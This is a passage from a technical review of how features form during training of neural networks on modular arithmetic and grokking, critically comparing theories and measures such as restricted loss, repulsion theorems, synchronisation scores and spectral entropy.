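| 6 | 100% | 99% | 1.65 | 1.41 |

At time 2 the canary is 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon, and the two animals lie in nearly the same direction. By time 6 the ratio has fallen to 1.2. A researcher with only the time 2 checkpoint might report a single "animal" feature, while one with only the last checkpoint might report separate features for canary and salmon.

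Branching also causes temporary errors. While the network treats the two animals alike, it assigns half of the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. The salmon's score for "can fly" rises from 0 to about 0.35 shortly before time 3 and then returns to 0. Saxe and colleagues call these errors illusory correlations and show that a network with only one weight matrix never produces them. In such a network the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), without the division by s, which gives 7.5τ for the broad components and 6.9τ for the fine ones. The network therefore learns both at about the same time, whereas adding a second layer makes differentiation happen in waves.

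The exact solution requires that the inputs be uncorrelated and that the components start in perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. When components overlap at the start, an additional term in the equations pushes each pair towards perpendicular directions, and this competition delays learning somewhat. Saxe and colleagues found that simulations starting from small random weights still followed the formula reasonably well. So did a network with a nonlinear (tanh) activation function trained on the same hierarchical data, though they caution that this probably depends on the problem.

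A theory of how features separate in modular addition has to include nonlinear neurons, because a linear network has nothing to learn from this task. In the complete addition table, each number appears exactly once with every possible answer, so the linear correlation between inputs and answers is zero once the averages are subtracted.

### Shared components before individual ones

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derive a related result for a simplified attention layer. Each prompt contains a series of examples (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and the network has to predict y for a new x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt and come from one of two families, or tasks, with equal probability. Some directions in the space of possible weights occur in both families, and others in only one.

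The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax function that standard attention uses to turn scores into proportions. Training reduces to the growth of one number λ for each direction and a single number v that multiplies all of them. The network has learned a direction when vλ² = 1. For a shared and an individual direction, the equations are

$$\tau\dot\lambda_{\text{shared}} = \tfrac{1}{a}\left(1 - v\lambda_{\text{shared}}^2\right)v\lambda_{\text{shared}}, \qquad \tau\dot\lambda_{\text{ind}} = \tfrac{1}{2a}\left(1 - v\lambda_{\text{ind}}^2\right)v\lambda_{\text{ind}}$$

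where a is the number of shared directions plus half the number of individual ones. Shared directions have twice the growth rate because they occur in twice as many prompts. If both start at the same small value α, then λ_ind stays close to √(αλ_shared) during early training.

In one of their simulations there are six shared and four individual directions, and α is 0.005. By this approximation, the individual directions are still at only 0.7% of their target when the shared ones reach theirs. But v has by then grown more than a hundredfold, and it speeds up everything that remains. The total learning time is therefore the sum of two periods:

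$$t = t_{\text{shared}} + t_{\text{individual}}$$

The shared period grows like 1/α, where α is the scale of the initial weights, while the individual period grows only like log(1/α). Starting from weights a tenth as large makes the shared period about ten times as long but adds only a roughly fixed amount to the individual period. Here the fine components depend on the broad ones to start growing, whereas each component grows independently in the exact solution for linear networks.

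The result rests on strong assumptions: two tasks, infinitely long prompts and starting weights that are multiples of the identity matrix. The relation between λ_ind and λ_shared comes from an approximation for early training, which Kwon and colleagues assume holds until the shared directions have finished growing. The starting weights also fix all the directions in advance, so the theory describes when each one grows, but none can rotate or branch. Kwon and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model on tasks of this kind, and its loss fell earlier when the tasks shared directions than when it trained on a single task. This agrees with the theory, but a loss curve alone can't show which directions grew first.

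### Neurons that push each other apart

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives the theory that comes closest to modular addition. It analyzes a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear neurons, no attention and no trained embedding, and divides training into three stages.

In the lazy stage, the hidden neurons barely change, and the output layer fits the training pairs using whatever random features those neurons happen to compute. The error signal that reaches the hidden layer then starts to carry information about the answers. In the independent stage, each neuron follows this signal on its own. It climbs an energy function of its input weights w,

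$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\right\rVert^2$$

Here σ(Xw) is the list of the neuron's outputs on all training pairs, and Ỹ contains the correct answers with their average subtracted. The energy is high when the neuron's output correlates with the answers. Tian proves that if the neurons square their input, the training data is the full addition table, and the modulus p is odd, then every local maximum of the energy is a wave of a single frequency, so each maximum represents one feature.

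All these maxima have the same height, p/16, whether the frequency makes a coarse distinction or a fine one. When p = 15, for example, frequency 5 repeats every three numbers and so distinguishes only the remainders after division by 3, whereas frequency 1 distinguishes all 15 numbers. The rule that broad distinctions come first depends on the data having a hierarchy of strengths, which modular addition lacks.

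Because the neurons climb independently, nothing stops many of them from choosing the same frequency. In the interactive stage they begin to affect each other. Let f_j be the list of neuron j's outputs on the training pairs, with the average subtracted, and let F̃ be the matrix with these lists as its columns. Once the output layer has adjusted to the current hidden neurons, the error signal contains the product F̃B, where

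$$B = \left(\tilde F^{\top}\tilde F + \eta I\right)^{-1}$$

and η is the weight decay. The repulsion theorem concerns the column of F̃B that belongs to neuron j:

$$[\tilde F B]_j = b_{jj} f_j + \sum_{l\neq j} b_{jl} f_l, \qquad \operatorname{sign}(b_{jl}) = -\operatorname{sign}\left(f_j^{\top} P f_l\right)$$

The matrix P removes most of what the other neurons could reproduce. If neurons j and l are still similar after that, b_jl is negative, and the signal for neuron j contains f_l with a minus sign.

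Two neurons are enough to see the effect. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9 (the cosine of the angle between them), and that η is 0.1. Then the column for neuron 1 is 2.75f₁ − 2.25f₂. Written in terms of what the neurons have in common and how they differ, this is

$$0.5\cdot\frac{f_1+f_2}{2} + 5\cdot\frac{f_1-f_2}{2}$$

The difference has ten times the weight of the common part, so the two neurons get signals that emphasise whatever already distinguishes them. If the similarity were zero, the difference and the common part would have the same weight.

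According to a second theorem, once the squaring neurons have learned some of the frequencies, the energy function changes so that its only local maxima are at the missing frequencies, which is where other neurons should move. This resembles the account of Kunin and colleagues, in which a dormant neuron grows by correcting the error that the active neurons leave. The choice of optimiser can also spread neurons across features. Tian shows that Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions, steers neurons away from features that other neurons have already learned.

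### What the test of the repulsion theorem measured

Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, examined when repulsion becomes visible during training. The network had 2,048 squaring neurons and trained on 2,016 input pairs, about 40% of the addition table modulo 71. At five checkpoints in each of five runs, Xu checked whether b_jl had the sign the theorem predicts for the 200 most similar pairs of neurons.

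| Epoch | Median agreement with the sign rule | Median similarity of the 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.865 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.895 | 0.22 |
| 175 | 0.955 | 0.40 |
| 250 | 0.970 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.985 | 0.64 |

Test accuracy passed 50% at about epoch 102. A check on one run with ReLU neurons gave 0.91 at epoch 100 and 1.000 at epoch 500. Xu concludes that the theorem holds for both kinds of neuron and that agreement rises as the network passes into the interactive stage.

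The numbers can't support that second conclusion, because the sign rule is an algebraic identity. Tian's proof uses only the formula for inverting a matrix, and it works for any set of activations as long as η is greater than zero. An untrained network satisfies it too. To save computation, Xu replaced P with a version P_η that includes all the neurons, but this doesn't help, since for two different neurons a line of algebra gives

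$$f_j^{\top} P_\eta f_l = -\eta^2\, b_{jl}$$

With exact arithmetic, the agreement would therefore be 1.000 at every epoch. The shortfall at epoch 50 probably comes from rounding. With a weight decay of 0.0002, η² is 0.00000004, so the test depends on the sign of a very small number.

Matching signs also don't show that neurons move apart. Before the signal in F̃B changes any weights, it passes through the training labels, another matrix and the slope of the activation function, any of which can alter its effect. In the last column of the table, the most similar pairs actually became more similar during training, from 0.20 to 0.64. Xu chose the pairs anew at each checkpoint, so this doesn't track any particular pair, but it's hard to reconcile with a repulsion strong enough to eliminate duplicates. Many duplicates are unavoidable here anyway, because there are only 35 frequencies for 2,048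 neurons, or about 58 neurons per frequency if they all survive.

Tian's own measurements suggest that interactions between neurons have little effect in this setting. With the same modulus and width, the matrix of similarities between neurons stayed within 8% of a diagonal matrix throughout training, which is the condition for treating the neurons as independent. Repulsion may matter more in narrow networks, where a duplicate neuron can leave a frequency without any neuron. Testing for repulsion directly would require following the same pairs of neurons over time and comparing them with a run in which the entries b_jl between different neurons are set to zero.

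Xu also looked for a sign of repulsion in the weight updates. In all 15 runs that generalised with squaring neurons, the updates to the input weights became concentrated in two directions at about epoch 174. This happened about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so the concentration can't have produced generalisation. With ReLU neurons, the updates didn't become concentrated in this way in any of 15 runs.

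### Forces between embedded numbers

Like the neurons, the embedded numbers must separate, so that later layers can tell the answers apart. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, examined this in a simplified transformer whose constant attention only adds the two embedded numbers. The modulus is 17, and the embedding has two dimensions, so each number is a point in a plane.

After training, the points usually form a grid or a circle. What matters to the later layers is the sum of two points, since that is all they receive. Muşat explains both shapes by forces between such sums:

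- Two sums with the same answer, such as 3 + 5 and 1 + 7, pull each other together with constant strength.
- Two sums with different answers push each other apart with a strength of one divided by their distance, because the network must fit a boundary between them. At a tenth of the distance, the push is ten times as strong.
- When two sums lie on the same side of the origin, each also pushes the other outwards along its own direction if they have the same answer, and in the opposite direction if they don't.

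The attraction and repulsion produce clustering, which leads to grids, while the outward push produces alignment, which leads to circles. Weight decay matters for alignment because it keeps the neurons' biases small. Each ReLU neuron then switches on along a line close to the origin, so the direction of a sum has more effect than its exact position.

To test whether these forces suffice, Muşat simulated 17 particles that moved under them alone, with no neural network. The particles ended in a circle in 17 of 100 simulations when all three forces had strength 1. Halving the alignment force eliminated the circles, and doubling it produced 56. Among 100 trained networks, the number of circles rose from 0 to 18 as weight decay increased.

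The match is good evidence that simple pairwise forces can produce both shapes. It doesn't prove that these forces act in the network, because Muşat proposed the formulas on qualitative grounds rather than deriving them from the loss. The simulation also rescales the particles at every step to keep their spread constant. And the networks do poorly at the task compared with the larger models. At the setting that produced 18 circles, the networks that formed circles averaged 60% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the others averaged 47%.

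Muşat's repulsion acts between inputs that need different answers, whereas the repulsion in Tian's theorem acts between neurons that duplicate each other's work. Muşat's two-dimensional embedding has room for only one circle, so the study can show how the numbers come to form a feature, but not how several frequencies end up in separate planes within one network.

### Attention heads that take on different roles

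The clearest observations of units specialising in a transformer come from models trained on language. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on ordinary text and tracked each attention head throughout (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*).

Their measure estimates a head's complexity. They hold the rest of the network fixed, make many small changes to the head's weights, and record how much the loss rises on average. The complexity is low if many changes leave the loss almost the same, because the weights then don't need to be specified precisely, and high if nearly every change raises the loss noticeably.

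The curves for different heads look alike early in training and then separate. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched what the heads did at the end of training. Some heads attend to the previous token, and others are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The heads with the highest complexity mostly memorise common short sequences of tokens.

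Similar curves don't prove that the heads began with the same function, because two heads can be equally complex and do different things, or both contribute little. More direct evidence comes from step 8,500, when the heads that later attended to the previous token or performed induction were helping to predict simple sequences of tokens. Their roles had changed by the end of training.

Specialisation also continued within a single type of head. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same complexity when measured on all text, but one had a much higher value than the other when measured only on computer code. Removing that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

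The measure assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows its true values for a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the numbers. They checked it against ablations and other methods, and examined some additional seeds.

There is much less evidence for transformers on algorithmic tasks. Most neurons in the network Nanda and colleagues studied ended up each specialised in a single frequency, but we can't tell from the finished network whether they previously shared a mixture of frequencies, duplicated each other or differed from the start. Muşat followed a transformer during training on modular addition, but its attention was constant, so there were no heads to differentiate. The theorems of Saxe's group and Tian apply to networks without attention, and those of Kwon's group apply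 to attention without softmax on a regression task.

The branching in Saxe's theory should be easiest to find in an algorithmic task whose data, unlike those of modular addition, contain both strong and weak distinctions. Specialisation doesn't need such a hierarchy, so researchers could study it in the standard one-layer model. They could compare the roles of the heads and neurons at every saved checkpoint, using the ablations that Nanda and colleagues ran on the finished network.

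## Whether internal features form before the network generalises

In the standard setup, a network fits its training pairs early and then gets most unseen pairs wrong for thousands of steps. The accuracy curves don't show whether the features that eventually solve the task grow gradually during that time or appear only when test accuracy rises.

Direct observations conflict on whether features form before the network generalises. He and colleagues report that one frequency is already the strongest in most neurons when memorisation ends. Gromov found no periodic structure in the weights or activations of a two-layer network while it overfitted, and saw it form only during grokking. Differences between the networks may partly explain the conflict, but the answer also depends on how one decides that a feature has formed.

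### What the progress measures register

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from ablations. Both start by using a two-dimensional Fourier transform to split the network's logits for all 12,769 input pairs (a, b) into waves in a and b.

The restricted loss is the loss after setting every term to zero except the constant term and the 20 terms that belong to the five key frequencies. Each frequency has four terms, the products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b. The restricted loss is low if the key frequencies alone would solve the task.

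To calculate the excluded loss, they delete only the key-frequency terms and compute the loss on the training pairs. They expect a memorised solution to be spread thinly over many waves, so deleting a few should hardly affect it. If the network computes its training answers from the key frequencies, deleting them should raise the loss a lot.

Two further measures describe how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies. If x₁, …, xₙ are the sizes of the Fourier components of a weight matrix, the Gini coefficient (which economists use for income inequality) is

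$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

The inverse participation ratio uses q_k, the share of the total power (the squared size) at frequency k:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_k q_k^2$$

When all 56 frequencies are equally strong, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the inverse participation ratio is 1/56, or 0.018. If only five have nonzero strength, and those five are equally strong, the Gini coefficient is 0.91 and the inverse participation ratio is 0.2.

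| Measure | If the features form early | If they form late |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Falls while the test loss is still high | Falls together with the test loss |
| Excluded loss | Rises while training and test loss are flat | Stays low until the test loss falls |
| Gini coefficient, inverse participation ratio | Rise while test accuracy is flat | Rise together with test accuracy |

The last row is less reliable than the others, because a matrix can become more concentrated without any change in its key frequencies. Suppose that five key frequencies have a power of 1 each and the other 51 have 0.5 each. The inverse participation ratio is then 0.019, barely above the value for a perfectly even spread. If weight decay removes the other 51, the ratio rises tenfold to 0.2, even though the five key frequencies do not change. A late rise in concentration can therefore mean either that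 the features formed late, or that they formed early and training removed the other frequencies late.

### Three phases in one run

Nanda and colleagues computed all of these measures except the inverse participation ratio at checkpoints of the training run whose final network they had reverse-engineered. They divide the run into three phases.

During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss stays high. The network fits its training pairs just as well without the key frequencies, so it isn't using them yet.

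From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, which they call circuit formation, training and test loss are both flat. But the excluded loss rises, which means the network's correct answers on the training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies. The restricted loss and the sum of the squared weights both begin to fall. The training predictions stay correct while the network replaces one way of producing them with another. They attribute this replacement to weight decay because the total size of the weights shrinks as it happens.

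The test loss falls only in the third phase, cleanup, which runs from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. By then the excluded loss has levelled off. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the Gini coefficients of the embedding and of the matrix that maps neurons to logits rise sharply. A researcher who tracked only the Gini coefficients would probably have concluded that the features formed when the network generalised, thousands of epochs after the excluded loss began to rise.

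A network can contain a working method and still get unseen pairs wrong, because the memorised solution adds what is essentially noise to the scores for those pairs. In an invented example, the key frequencies give the correct answer 6 points more than each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorised solution adds an independent random amount to every score. The network then gets the pair wrong if any wrong answer's random amount exceeds the correct answer's by more than 6 points.

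| Standard deviation of the added noise | Unseen pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 91% |

The useful part of the network is the same in all three rows. The first halving of the noise raises accuracy only a little and the second raises it a lot, so a steady decay of the memorised part is enough to make accuracy rise suddenly.

The runs with the other seeds memorised at about the same time, so they differ mainly in how long the later phases last. The paper's appendix shows similar phases for other seeds and architectures.

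The main weakness of the two losses is that they depend on five key frequencies identified from the finished network, so nobody could have computed either loss during the run. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general criterion for predicting when the transition will come. Choosing the frequencies this way also leaves open whether the restricted loss at, say, epoch 5,000 is lower for these five than for five others. A researcher could test this by computing the same loss for many random sets of five.

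The early fall in the restricted loss may also depend on the setup or on measuring loss rather than accuracy. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with p = 197 and a weight decay of 0.1, a tenth of the standard value. In the one run for which they show Fourier measures, accuracy using only the dominant frequencies closely followed ordinary test accuracy. Unlike loss, accuracy ignores how close the correct answer came to being ranked first, so it may have hidden a gradual improvement.

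### A feature that is present but not yet used

The restricted loss is computed from the network's output, so it would stay high even if the hidden layer already carried a useful feature that the output layer ignored. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, fit a second output layer to distinguish this case from one in which the hidden layer has no useful feature.

At a given checkpoint, they take the hidden activations h(x) for the training pairs only and find the matrix B that minimises

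$$\sum_{x\in\text{train}}\left\lVert B^{\top}h(x)-t(x)\right\rVert^2+\tau\lVert B\rVert^2$$

where t(x) is the correct answer written as a vector and τ penalises large weights. This is ridge regression. They then test the refitted output layer on unseen pairs. They never install it in the network, so it has no effect on training. If it generalises and the network's own output layer doesn't, the hidden layer contains the necessary information and the network isn't yet using it properly.

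Their main experiment has 20 runs of a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, p = 31, and 768 of the 961 pairs in the training set. Each run has new starting weights and a new split of the pairs. They used development runs to choose the period from update 4,500 to 12,000, and fixed it before starting these 20. Within that period, every run classified every training pair correctly at every update, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98%. With the refitted output layer, this accuracy was first recorded at 90% at update 6,500 in every run. With the network's own output layer, it reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later.

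The training loss stays flat at around 1.5, well above zero. A network that gives all 31 answers equal probability would have a loss of 3.4. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct answer, which leaves 2.6% on average for each wrong one. The network can therefore get every training pair right, because the correct answer only needs the highest probability. Once it does, the loss measures its confidence in the correct answers, which can stay constant while the hidden layer changes.

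The training method makes this easier. For the hidden weights, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use an update related to Muon but without momentum. They decompose the gradient matrix into directions with different strengths, UΣZᵀ, discard the strengths Σ, and take a step of fixed length along all the directions equally:

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t+\eta\,\frac{UZ^{\top}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}}}$$

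η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and the rank is the number of directions in the gradient. The output layer also takes steps of fixed length, in the direction of its ordinary gradient. Unlike in plain gradient descent, the steps don't shrink when the gradient does, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat.

The share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on a + b also rises over the period, from about 0.02 to 0.12. An ideal solution with squaring neurons reaches only 0.4, because squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b as well as a + b.

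The share can rise because the useful part grows or because the rest shrinks, and the training settings suggest that shrinking matters a lot. The hidden layer's random starting weights have a total norm of about 770 and decay by a factor of 0.99955 per update. At update 4,500, what remains of them still has a norm of about 100, while the part learned since the start can have a norm of at most 58. By update 12,000, the random remainder is down to about 3.5. The learned part can't be the larger one before about update 5,600, shortly before the refitted layer succeeds. So the period of flat loss resembles cleanup at least as much as the formation of new features.

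Refitting the output layer also can't show why the network's own output layer is late. The hidden features may have kept improving after update 6,500, or the output layer may have needed time to adjust to features that were already good enough. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that the comparison also doesn't separate the direction of the features from their scale.

They prove that the same sequence of events can occur in principle. For large primes p and a random 80% of the pairs, they construct starting weights that keep the training loss within 5% of any chosen positive level. With these weights, the refitted layer is accurate from the first update on, while the network's own layer becomes accurate only at a chosen later time. The construction needs p²(p − 1)² hidden neurons, which would be 864,900 for p = 31. Nothing shows that ordinary random weights ever lead to such a state. The hidden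 layer can represent every function of the two inputs from the start, and the refitted layer improves because ridge regression picks a better combination of the features already there.

The flat loss requires careful tuning. For networks with three to five hidden layers at p = 31, between 38 and 40 of 40 runs met a strict criterion that required most of the rise in accuracy to occur during a stretch of flat loss. No run met it when the prime was 23, the width was doubled, or training used an ordinary gradient direction with a fixed step length. The networks trained with the ordinary direction still generalised, but their training loss fell at the same time.

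### The same test in a transformer

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeated the test in a one-block transformer with p = 113, using 20% of the pairs for training. The network follows the standard model, except that it rescales the final activations to a fixed size and multiplies the logits by a trained number, the output gain. The gain starts at 2 and decays towards 1 over roughly 5,000 updates. As it shrinks, the network's predictions become less confident, but its answers don't change.

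In all ten runs, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy on unseen pairs improved, even though the model got every training pair right at every recorded checkpoint in the scored period. The decaying gain caused the rise. When the gain was held fixed, the training loss fell as accuracy improved in all nine runs. The result still shows that generalisation doesn't need a falling training loss, but an ordinary transformer wouldn't behave this way.

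The refitted output layer reached 50% accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network's own output layer, the opposite order from before. The order differs because the two networks carry different numbers of frequencies. In the network with one hidden layer, every frequency helps on unseen pairs. But the transformer's final activations carry only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies at that stage, and ridge regression weights all 56 equally.

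When limited to the eight frequencies with the most power on the training pairs, the refitted layer generalised before the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. The choice of frequencies uses only the current checkpoint and the training data, so unlike the restricted loss, it doesn't rely on hindsight.

They then limited the network's own logits to the same eight frequencies, without refitting anything, and these limited logits led by about as much. So the transformer's output layer was already reading the useful frequencies correctly. Its answers were wrong because memorised terms at other frequencies outweighed the useful ones. This fits Nanda and colleagues' account of cleanup, and it differs from the case where the output layer does not use a useful feature.

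No single test can establish whether a feature is "present". In the same transformer checkpoints, the features can appear to form before or after generalisation, depending on how the researcher reads them out. A test may fail to find a feature only because it is poorly matched to how the network stores the information.

### When the date depends on the coordinates

Sivasankar's comparison shows how much such choices can change the date. For multiplication, as described earlier, the suitable order lists the answers by exponent. The study covers multiplication modulo each of three primes and composition in six finite groups, with 20 seeds for each of the nine tasks.

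The measure works as follows. For each neuron in the MLP of the first block, average its activation over all input pairs with the same answer. Split the resulting list into waves and note the strongest frequency. If the most popular of R frequencies is the strongest one in a fraction m of the neurons, the score is

$$\frac{m-1/R}{1-1/R}$$

The score is 1 if all the neurons agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. Sivasankar counts a network as synchronised once the score reaches 0.5, but also uses a stricter rule that requires the score to stay there for 500 steps. The next table uses the stricter rule and leaves out runs that never met it. Negative numbers mean that synchronisation came after generalisation.

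| Prime | Order of the answers | Synchronised before generalising | Mean lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | By exponent | 19 of 20 | 1,960 |
| 59 | By size | 1 of 18 | −2,311 |
| 97 | By exponent | 17 of 19 | 1,237 |
| 97 | By size | 1 of 11 | −1,327 |
| 113 | By exponent | 13 of 20 | 405 |
| 113 | By size | 0 of 18 | −2,306 |

Both orders use the same activations from the same networks. A researcher who listed the answers by size would conclude that structure forms well after generalisation, while one who listed them by exponent would usually conclude that it forms before. The fixed threshold explains part of this difference, but not why structure appears earlier in one order than in the other.

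Even when synchronisation comes before generalisation, its lead is weak evidence that the two are related. Of the 180 runs, 179 generalised, and in all 179 the network memorised its training set first. In all nine tasks, memorisation also preceded generalisation by a wider average margin than synchronisation did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training pairs will come before grokking, whether or not it helps cause it.

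Runs that synchronise early show only a weak tendency to generalise early, whereas one would expect a strong one if synchronisation caused generalisation. The correlation between the two times, computed on ranks within each task and pooled over 178 runs, is 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. For multiplication modulo 113, the step at which a network generalised had a standard deviation of 289 across seeds, while the gap between synchronisation and generalisation had a standard deviation of 1,124. Adding the average gap to the synchronisation step would therefore predict the generalisation step much less accurately than always guessing the average generalisation step.

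Another possible explanation for the weak correlation is that generalisation requires both the structure and the decay of the memorised solution. The length of the wait may then depend mostly on the decay, which a measure of agreement between neurons can't detect.

Sivasankar withdrew the first version's claims that synchronisation during modular addition is a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit. The experiment behind the causal claim changed the weight decay after synchronisation but never changed synchronisation itself. The significance test compared the measure with shuffled data whose scores varied only by rounding error. The original multiplication analysis averaged activations over inputs with the same sum, although the answer in a multiplication task is the product. The current version doesn't re-examine the addition runs, so its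 controlled comparisons don't cover modular addition, the task that most of this literature uses.

The measure detects agreement on only one frequency, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues use three to five. If neurons were split evenly over five of 56 frequencies, the score would be 0.19 and the network would never count as synchronised, even if its features had fully formed. The layer may also not matter much. In one addition network from the earlier work, deleting it lowered accuracy by only 12 percentage points, while deleting any other component lowered it by at least 88.

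For one of the six groups, the permutations of five objects under composition, the neurons unexpectedly synchronised in 10 of 20 runs before the network had memorised its training set. On this task, then, networks often build features before they finish memorising.

### Gradual change or a single switch

Tanishq Kumar, Blake Bordelon and colleagues proposed instead that grokking is a switch from *lazy* training, in which the hidden layers barely change (as in the first stage of Tian's theory), to *rich* training, in which the hidden features change. On this view, features should form late, and little should happen inside the network during the plateau.

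Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue against a single switch in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They measured the effective rank of the activations just before the output matrix, roughly the number of directions that carry an appreciable part of the variation. The effective rank changed continuously throughout training, including while the network fitted only its training pairs. They measured it only on training pairs, so the changes reflect how the network handled examples it already answered correctly.

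They also question one of the main experimental arguments for the switch. To make a network lazier, one can multiply its output by a large number α and divide the learning rate by α² to keep the size of the updates constant. This works for plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss. AdamW, however, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so α cancels out almost entirely:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,\frac{\alpha\, m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 v}}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

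where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. With α = 10, dividing the learning rate by 100 therefore just makes the updates about 100 times smaller, and it weakens the weight decay by the same factor. Such a network takes longer to generalise for reasons unrelated to laziness. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the effect reversed, and a larger α made the network generalise sooner.

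The placement of layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, also affected the timing. Networks with normalisation before the MLP generalised fastest and were the earliest to develop clear frequency bands in the embedding. The variants came in the same order for both events, which links periodic structure to generalisation more closely than seeing the structure appear first within one run does. But normalisation changes many things at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the structure as the cause.

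The continuous change in effective rank is evidence against a long period in which the features do not change, but it does not show whether any one frequency grows gradually. The published comparison between variants averages five seeds, and an average over runs that each jump at a different moment looks smooth. Effective rank also summarises the whole layer, so it can change steadily while individual features appear suddenly.

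### Measures without a Fourier basis

Effective rank has the advantage that nobody has to know the right frequencies, or the right order of the answers, to compute it. Spectral entropy is a close relative. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, take the activations before the output layer for 512 training pairs, find the perpendicular directions along which they vary, and write p_k for the share of the variance along direction k. With d = 128 directions, the entropy is

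$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k$$

The measure of how evenly variance is spread across directions is 1 if all directions carry the same variance and 0 if one direction carries all of it. In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the networks generalised, at about step 14,360 on average. This is equivalent to going from 44 equally strong directions to 19.

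The decline in entropy began soon after memorisation and continued through the plateau. In five additional runs, the researchers computed how closely the main directions matched waves in a + b. The match rose from 0.12 to about 0.25 while the network memorised, and to about 0.62 by the time it generalised. These curves are good evidence that the representation changes early in an ordinary transformer, and computing them doesn't require knowing the final key frequencies. The correlation between entropy and match (−0.82) adds less evidence than it seems to, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will be negatively correlated.

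Truong and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the network generalises after the entropy crosses a critical value of 0.609. That number is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation in ten runs, so we should expect the runs to generalise near it. The individual values range from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy falls steadily, a run that generalises at 0.654 does so before it reaches the supposed threshold. The reported lead of 1,020 steps in all ten runs comes from a separate rule, based on a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps.

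Their forecasts have a similar problem. For a run left out of the fitting, the average error is 3.2% for predictions made right before generalisation. At other times, the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction.

The paper stands out for intervening on the representation. At every training step, the researchers replaced each example's activations with a mixture of 90% its own and 10% another example's, which works against the fall in entropy. The ten runs with mixing generalised about 5,000 steps later on average than ten normal runs (p = 0.044). When the researchers also made the size of the weights follow its normal course, 28 of 30 runs generalised, with a delay of about 8,300 steps.

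The delay shows that mixing slows generalisation, but not that it does so by keeping the entropy high. Adding a tenth of an unrelated example to every representation also makes the task noisier, which could slow generalisation by itself. According to the paper, mixing kept the entropy above the critical value. If so, all ten mixed networks generalised without crossing it, which would mean that crossing it isn't necessary. The paper also includes MLPs whose entropy collapsed but which never generalised, so crossing it isn't sufficient either.

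A measure based on shape gives a later date. Tang and colleagues treated the embedded numbers as a cloud of points and connected every pair closer than some distance. As this distance grows, loops of connected points appear, then disappear once links across the middle fill them in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it exists. A clean circle gives one loop with high persistence, while a random cloud gives many with low persistence.

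In their transformers with p = 197, the highest persistence stayed at about 0.08 throughout memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalised. The rise and the generalisation both came around step 15,000 to 20,000 when 30% of the pairs were used for training, and around step 35,000 to 45,000 when 20% were. To check that the loop wasn't a by-product of long training, they shuffled some of the training labels. The networks still generalised and the loop appeared with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more, the networks failed to generalise within 60,000 steps and the loop signal broke down.

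So the loop becomes detectable only as the network generalises. The circles could still have formed earlier, because persistence depends on how cleanly the points lie on the loop, and noise from the other frequencies can hide a circle that already exists. The same noise keeps the Gini coefficient low and strongly affects test accuracy, so all three measures change late. Excluded loss rises early because it depends on whether the network uses the key frequencies, even if the others are still present.

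### Interventions that would prove more than a lead

If structure exists before a network generalises, generalisation can't have produced it, but the order of events proves nothing more. The structure may cause the later generalisation, or both may result from something else, such as weight decay acting on the whole network. The comparison with memorisation shows how easily structure can appear before generalisation.

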